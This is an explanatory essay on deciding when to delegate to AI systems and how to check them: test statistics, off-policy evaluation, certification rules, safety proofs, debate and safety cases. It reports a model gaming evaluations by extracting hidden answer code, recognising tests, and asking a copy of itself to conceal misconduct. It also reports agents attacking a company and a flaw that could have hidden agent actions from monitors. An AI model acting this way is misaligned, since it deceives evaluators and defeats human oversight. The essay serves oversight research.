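Economists have long studied the same trade-off in organizations. The conference version of *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two well-known models. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) showed that delegation becomes attractive when the agent is well informed and shares the principal's aims. Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) showed that the best way to organize decisions depends on how closely the principal and agent agree. Both models assume that the principal knows the agent's bias, which Herrmann and colleagues consider unrealistic for AI systems.

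Suppose a shop orders stock to match demand, and its loss is the square of the difference between the two. The owner's forecast of demand has a standard deviation of 10 units, so if she orders the mean, her average loss is 100. A system predicts demand exactly but orders b units too many, so its loss is b². If the owner knows b, she should let the system order when b is below 10.

If b is uncertain, the average loss becomes

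(average of b)² + variance of b

A system that always orders 8 units too many has a loss of 64, so the owner should use it. A system that is equally likely to have a bias of 0 or 16 also has an average bias of 8, but its average loss is 64 + 64 = 128, so she should order the stock herself. With this measure of loss, uncertainty about a system's values counts against delegation even if the average bias is acceptable. She would benefit from finding out which bias the system has, because she could then use it if the bias is 0 and reject it if the bias is 16.

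### What the comparison leaves out

These examples treat each decision separately. Over a long series of decisions, errors can compound, and one choice can change the value of the next, as when a company deletes its backup copies one by one. A principal who plans to delegate a series therefore has to compare whole series of choices. Herrmann and colleagues leave this extension to future work.

Herrmann and colleagues also assume that both sides maximize expected value, though they acknowledge that systems based on neural networks may not. Such a system might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or choose differently when the same problem is presented in another form. They argue that their results still show the minimum that alignment requires. If broad delegation requires near agreement even with a rational system whose reasoning is easy to understand, they expect delegating to an opaque one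 to be harder.

That argument is plausible for inconsistent systems, but it doesn't apply to every system that departs from maximizing. A quantilizer, for example, can do far less damage than a maximizer with the same flawed value model. The comparison of average payoffs also works for any system, because it depends only on what the system would choose and what those choices are worth. Predicting those choices is harder. If a system maximizes expected value, we can infer its beliefs and values from past choices and use them to help predict what it will do in new situations. But if its choices depend on the wording of the problem, good results on one set of decisions are weaker evidence about the next.

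A principal could instead learn by trial whether to delegate. Herrmann and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, in which the principal repeatedly chooses between delegating and deciding alone without knowing the average payoff of either. They used a standard method that favours the option with the better record but adds a bonus for the one tried less often. In preliminary simulations, the method settled on the better option when payoffs did not vary too much.

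Learning can be slow when payoffs vary. In the first box example, the two choices differ by only 0.08 points on average, while single payoffs range from −5 to 8. The principal would need about 105,000 trials of each choice to measure the difference to within half its size with 95% confidence. The delay does little harm in this case, because the worse choice is only slightly worse on average.

Trial and error doesn't work when a single mistake would be ruinous, because a company bankrupted by one wrong decision can't use that experience to choose better next time. Herrmann and colleagues therefore recommend calculating in advance for decisions that are rare or have high stakes. But the calculation depends on the principal's own beliefs about the system's accuracy, values and reach. A principal who wrongly believes that a system shares her values can follow every step correctly and still hand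 it a decision she should have kept, so she needs evidence for those beliefs before the system acts.

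## What can be checked before and after the system acts

To decide whether to trust the system, a principal can look at test results, check a single decision, look for a mathematical proof, or have someone else judge the system's work. Most of these checks support a narrower claim than she would like to make.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a system passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a record would be (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

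(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p ≈ −ln 0.05 / n ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a system that passes 1,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of 0.3%. If it makes 10,000 decisions a day, it might fail 30 times a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without its test driver intervening. The paper concludes that the car's failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a car that failed once per million miles on average would have a 37% chance of producing the same record. At 95% confidence, the record shows only that the rate is below three per million miles. The paper adds that even this inference may stop holding, for example if human drivers get used to autonomous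 cars and drive more aggressively around them.

The rule of three requires tests that are independent and resemble the system's real work. One AI system's attempts at the same task usually all succeed or all fail, so 1,000 attempts spread over 50 tasks may provide little more evidence than 50 independent tests. The system may also face situations in its real work that no tester thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

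### Records of an earlier policy

A company with years of records from an old system may hope to use them to judge a new one without running it. This is off-policy evaluation. The standard method gives each old record a weight:

weight = product over all steps of π(a | s) / b(a | s)

Here b(a | s) is the old policy's probability of taking the recorded action a in situation s, and π(a | s) is the new policy's. If we multiply each record's result by its weight and average the products, we get an estimate of the new policy's value. This estimate is right on average, as long as the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take.

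The weights become extreme over long tasks. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to take the recorded action at every step, the weight after 20 steps is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325. Weights average 1 across the old records, so at most about one record in 3,325 can have a weight that large, and a few such records can determine the estimate.

Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the new one takes the first action 75% of the time. The last column of the table is 10,000 divided by the average squared weight, a common measure of how many records collected under the new policy would be equally informative.

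| Steps | Largest possible weight | What 10,000 old records are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 8,000 |
| 10 | 58 | 1,074 |
| 20 | 3,325 | 115 |
| 50 | 638 million | less than 1 |

If the new policy always took the first action, only about one old record in a million would match it for 20 steps. A predictive model can fill in for the missing records, but its errors can grow with the square of the plan's length, as the simulation lemma showed. Old records are therefore most useful for decisions that take few steps and for new policies that are similar to the old one.

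### Three readings of one test

Even a test of the right system on new tasks needs a rule for scoring the results. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests it would face.

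| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. METR's usual method counts cheating as failure, which is useful to a principal who wants to know whether the system will do a task as she asked. But this may understate what the system can do, because a model that cheated might have solved the task honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Discarding attempts that involved cheating avoids assuming the model would have failed, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

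METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the general trend in AI capabilities to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

### Systems that recognize a test

A system may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose it recognizes a share r of the tests and behaves well in all of those, whatever it would do in real use. Only the remaining tests are informative, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 3/n to

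3 / (n × (1 − r))

The tester usually doesn't know r. If r is 90%, 3,000 clean tests show only that the failure rate is below 1%, instead of 0.1%. If r is 100%, they show nothing about the failure rate in real use.

METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. The model's misbehaviour was still fairly overt, and METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported it. More dangerous tendencies would probably have been visible too. METR would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because training might have taught them to evade detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct.

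A clean record is hard to interpret because a well-behaved system and one that hides its misbehaviour perfectly would both produce it. METR concludes that testing a finished model before release cannot settle which kind of system it is, and that evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems.

### Whether the forecast or the decision rule was at fault

After a bad result, the principal needs to know what to repair. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, a paper under review, prove that watching a system's failures may never reveal this. They divide the regret into two parts:

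regret = A + W

A is the regret the system would have if its decision rule had a perfect predictive model. W is the further loss from using its actual model. W can be negative, because a wrong forecast sometimes happens to help a weak decision rule.

Suppose a delivery system takes the main road every day, which takes 60 minutes, although another route would take 40. Its predictive model predicts 70 minutes for every other route, and its decision rule considers only direct routes. If the faster route is direct, the forecast is at fault, because the rule would have chosen that route with a correct forecast. If the faster route includes a ferry, and so isn't direct, the rule is at fault, because it would have excluded that route even with a correct forecast. The records are identical in both cases, because the system always takes the main road and predicts its time correctly.

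Observing more days of driving won't reveal the cause. An observer who knows only that the system loses 20 minutes can do no better than attribute 10 minutes to each cause, which is off by 10 minutes whichever cause is responsible. Zhu and colleagues prove more generally that, for some families of environments, any method that relies only on observation has a worst-case average error of at least half the loss. Sending one van along the fastest direct alternative would identify the cause. In their experiments with 400 pairs of artificial environments, targeted trials of this kind raised the share of correct attributions from 50.25% to 100%.

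### Certifying one decision

Zhu and colleagues' solution is to stop asking whether a predictive model is good in general and to ask whether the evidence justifies one proposed change. The system compares a candidate plan with a reference plan, such as its current behaviour. Let S be the estimated advantage of the candidate according to the predictive model, B a bound on the model's error about that advantage, and ξ a bound on the error in calculating it. The system accepts the candidate only if

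S − B − ξ > 0

The candidate plan is better than the reference plan if its predicted advantage exceeds the sum of the error limits and those limits hold. With a predicted advantage of 8 points, a model error of at most 5 and a calculation error of at most 1, the true advantage is at least 2 points. If the model error could be as large as 9 points, the system would keep the reference plan and gather evidence about how the two plans compare. The basic guarantee needed an error limit for every available action, but this rule needs one only for the difference between two plans. A system that replans at every step can apply the same test each time and return to the reference behaviour whenever the test fails.

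One way to find B is to use earlier comparisons in which someone measured the true advantage. With 99 such comparisons, B can be the 95th smallest error. The next error then exceeds B at most 5% of the time, if the new comparison is typical of the earlier ones. The 5% limit applies to all proposals, including those the system rejects. If the system accepts only 10% of proposals, up to half of the accepted ones could be harmful and the guarantee would still hold. The optimizer's curse makes this a practical concern, because proposals with overestimated advantages are the most likely to pass.

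The principal can also check the certificates by adding up the accepted gains. On a scale that ends at 100 points, a system that starts at 60 can make at most eight improvements of at least 5 points each. If the principal receives nine certificates for improvements of that size, at least one is wrong.

### The price of a small advantage

The evidence needed grows with the inverse square of the advantage. The average of n noisy observations has an error proportional to 1/√n, so detecting an advantage half as large takes four times as many observations. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this. In their model, the true advantage is γ or −γ in suitable units. A method that accepts the good plan at least 95% of the time and the bad one at most 5% of the time needs at least

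n ≥ 0.166 / γ²

Proving an advantage of 0.01 takes about 1,660 observations, and proving one of 0.001 takes about 166,000. A principal can often leave such small advantages unproved, since she loses little by keeping the reference plan.

Certifying the whole predictive model in advance takes much more data. For an environment with 16 situations and four actions, rewards of at most 1 point per step and 95% confidence, the paper's formula requires about a million observations to certify a margin of 0.6 points over 4 steps, and about 120 million over 12 steps. These are worst-case figures, and one audit can serve many later decisions. In one experiment, a shared audit of 664 observations covered 200 requests that would otherwise have needed 350,400 observations.

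### What the experiments support

Zhu and colleagues first tested the rule in artificial environments with 16 situations, four actions and plans of 4 to 12 steps. Over 11,520 requests, it cut harmful use of the predictive model from 5.10% to 0.30%. They also varied the true advantage and found that halving it roughly quadrupled the evidence needed. The measured exponent was 2.014, almost exactly as predicted.

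They then applied the rule to two small language models that call software tools. A separate predictive model proposed a revision to each action, and each rule decided whether to accept it. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on BFCL, a test of tool calling, and the average over BFCL and two other tests.

| Rule | Llama-3.1-8B, BFCL | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Qwen3-8B, BFCL | Qwen3-8B, average |
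|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never revise | 69.1 | 63.5 | 76.4 | 74.0 |
| Always revise | 22.5 | 50.8 | 21.9 | 50.7 |
| Revise if a consistency check passes | 46.4 | 80.1 | 47.8 | 81.0 |
| Dual-Frontier | 78.1 | 91.6 | 79.4 | 92.0 |

Most of Dual-Frontier's lead over the consistency check comes from BFCL, where following the predictive model usually did harm. On the other two tests, the two rules differed by at most 1.6 percentage points. Dual-Frontier's main benefit was therefore in identifying when to ignore the predictive model.

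The strongest guarantees apply to the small environments, where someone can sample every action in every situation. The tool tests use a calibrated version of the rule, so they provide evidence that it works there but don't prove it. Dual-Frontier also measures advantage by the rewards it receives. If those rewards come from a flawed value model, the certificate shows only that a plan is better by that flawed standard. A certified plan can also be dangerous if the reference plan was even worse.

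### Proofs of safety

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees that cover a system's behaviour as a whole. They call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical model that makes predictions. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of a violation, that anyone can check.

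Unlike testing, a proof can cover every input, including those no tester would try. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

But a proof inherits any error in the world model or the specification. Suppose the proof shows that a violation has a probability of at most h in the world model. If the world model misplaces at most a share t of the probability over the whole course of events, and harms that the specification leaves out have a probability of at most m, then

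probability of harm ≤ h + t + m

With h at one in a billion and t and m at one in a thousand each, the bound is about one in 500. A better proof would hardly change it, because t and m make up nearly all of it. Testing the world model doesn't avoid the problem, because showing that reality departs from it less than once in a million trials again takes three million trials. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that mathematically guaranteeing an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible.

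Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They propose using several world models and specifications, or probability distributions over them, and making the world model cautious. For example, a car's world model could assume that the vehicle in front might brake as hard as physically possible at any moment. Engineers could then prove that the car never hits it without estimating how often drivers brake that hard, but the car would leave larger gaps than it usually needs. This works when engineers can list everything that might happen, which is much easier for braking than for the effects of an AI system that sends messages and writes software.

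AI has been compared with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the collapse rate to below 0.4% per decade. Imperfect models can therefore make a system much safer. However, the comparison doesn't show that anyone can model a society's response to an AI system as well as engineers model the load on a bridge.

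Progress since 2024 has come mainly in settings small enough to analyze. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyze. It cites results that measure the error the simplification introduces and guarantee safe improvements to a policy. The paper sets out a research programme, and the general-purpose system it describes doesn't exist yet.

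### Bounding harm when the true model is unknown

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) addresses the case where nobody knows which world model is right. Its method keeps a set of possible models, called theories, and judges each action by the most pessimistic one, as in worst-case planning.

Their rule lists the theories from most to least probable given the data. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a share α of the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. The estimated risk is the highest chance of harm that any remaining theory predicts. In this example, four theories started out equally likely:

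| Theory | Probability now | Predicted chance of harm | Share of the running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% | 100% |
| B | 30% | 1% | 33% |
| C | 9% | 2% | 9.1% |
| D | 1% | 40% | 1% |

The guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, the one it had before any data. The argument has three steps:

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δ times its prior, however much data arrives.
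2. The running total is never more than 1, so the true theory's share of it stays above α and the rule keeps that theory.
3. The highest prediction among the remaining theories is therefore at least the true chance of harm.

For 95% confidence in the example, α must be below 1.25%. At 1.2%, the rule drops theory D and bounds the risk at 2%. For 99% confidence, α must be below 0.25%, which brings D back and raises the bound to 40%. A simple average over the theories would give a risk of 0.94% in both cases. With 1,000 equally likely theories instead of four, α would have to be 250 times smaller, so considering more theories makes the rule more cautious.

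Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated slot machine with ten levers, which explodes if a payoff exceeds a limit. With a very small α, the system rejected almost every lever and earned little. With a large α, it rarely rejected any and often caused an explosion. With values in between, it did about as well as a simple average over the theories. At large α, the rule also tended to underestimate the risk of the dangerous levers and overestimate that of the safer ones, so its overall record looked good despite its errors about the dangerous levers, where accuracy mattered most.

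The limit on each action's risk matters too. Even a rule that knew the true theory caused many explosions when it allowed any action with a risk of up to 10%. If each action has a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion over 25 actions is 93%.

As with other worst-case rules, the guarantee holds only if the true theory is on the list. It also requires someone to define harm and calculate the probabilities, which is far beyond current methods for a realistic set of theories. Bengio and colleagues list these among their open problems, along with the danger that an agent finds loopholes in a learned estimate of risk, as planners do with learned simulators. However, their rule can help when an agent might tamper with the instruments that record harm. While the instruments work properly, no data can distinguish the theory "harm occurred" from "the instruments recorded harm". With a small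 enough α, the rule keeps both theories, so it can block a first attempt to tamper with the instruments if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

### Judging work that people cannot assess alone

When nobody can write a specification, people have to judge the system's proposals, and they can sometimes judge proposals they couldn't have produced. A dispatcher can quickly check that a delivery plan for 100 vans visits every customer on time, even if she could never have found the plan herself. But checking that no cheaper plan exists, or that the plan has no harmful side effects, may be as hard as the original problem.

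Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that a second AI system could help a human judge by arguing against the first. Suppose an honest system and a dishonest one disagree about the total of a million invoices. The judge asks the dishonest system for the total of each half, and at least one of its answers must be wrong. The honest system points to that half, and the judge asks again. After 20 rounds, only one invoice is left, which the judge can read herself. In theory, if both systems argue perfectly, a judge who can check only short arguments can settle far harder questions by debate than by reading one system's proof.

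Debate between two AI systems fails if the honest system can't find the mistake in the other's argument. A dishonest system might present an argument of 100 steps, one of them false, that is so complicated that its opponent can tell something is wrong but not which step. Checking one step at random exposes the flaw 1% of the time. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, addresses arguments whose flaws are hard to locate. One system, the prover, divides a claim into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, gives each of these a probability, and the prover chooses one to dispute. They repeat this until the judge can check a claim directly. The estimator never has to locate the flaw. If an argument has 100 independent steps, the estimator could give each one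 a probability of 99%, which gives the whole argument a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The prover then gains little by disputing any single estimate.

However, a sound argument of 100 steps could also receive 37%. The guarantee therefore assumes that a true claim has a stable argument, one whose conclusion still holds when the probabilities of its parts are slightly wrong. Under that assumption, the honest side can win with about as much computation as its opponent. Many practical arguments may not be stable.

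Experiments in which judges oversee AI systems stronger than themselves have had mixed results. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88% and of weaker AI judges from 48% to 76%. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how often a weaker AI system successfully oversaw a stronger one in four games. They rated the systems on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect about 9% of the points. At that gap, oversight succeeded in 51.7% of debates, but in only 13.5% of games of Mafia (a game of hidden roles), 10.0% of attempts to find a flaw planted in code, and 9.4% of war games.

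Oversight may still work despite these low success rates, because real overseers can use several checks and refuse proposals they don't understand. But the rates come from tasks where the stronger side was trying to deceive, and they fell further as the overseen systems became stronger.

### Finding the first error

After a long run, a reviewer often needs to find the first mistake, since later errors may only follow from it. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models do this. Human experts labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs by tool-using agents as helpful, neutral or harmful, and two experts working separately agreed on 89.1% of steps.

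The best of 20 models, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly, but it identified the first harmful step, or correctly found that there was none, in only 65.8% of runs. The models tended to rate steps too favourably and had trouble telling harmless exploration from mistakes. The test predates the leading models of mid-2026, which may do better.

Imperfect review still helps choose between attempts. Fan and colleagues had models choose one of eight attempts at each of a set of web research tasks. The best model chose a successful attempt 56.6% of the time when it considered only the outcome, and 64.2% when it also considered the steps. A perfect model would have reached 77.4%, because all eight attempts failed on the remaining tasks.

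Reviewing an agent's steps can mislead developers if they also use the same judgments to train it. Chen and colleagues warn that training and evaluation signals may share assumptions about what counts as progress. An agent could then learn to take steps that look productive, and the evaluation would rate them highly. Similarly, Wang and colleagues argue that when predictive models are used as evaluators, their evidence is only as good as their independence from the system under test.

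### What safety cases claim

Developers have begun to combine these kinds of evidence in safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced AI systems use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic suggested that the conclusion of a safety case should ideally be a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

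OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to public release. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. The company acknowledges that during research it cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm, so it relies heavily on isolation and monitoring. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, a change that followed its agents' July attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

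A case of this kind is an argument that harm is unlikely even if the system chooses badly, so it doesn't require accurate forecasts or a correct value model. As with an ensemble of reward models, its strength depends heavily on whether the safeguards share flaws. If two safeguards each miss one attack in 1,000 and fail independently, both miss one in a million. Testers can then establish each safeguard's rate by running 3,000 trials without a miss, instead of three million on the pair. But if 1% of the first safeguard's misses have a cause that also defeats the second, the combined rate is about 11 in a million.

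Outside reviewers found a weakness that could have undermined one of these layers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

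Such reviews are also not fully independent. OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on confidential information. OpenAI's review did not lead METR to change its conclusions, but METR advised the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* asks developers for evidence on whether their internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and whether training may hide signs of worse misalignment.
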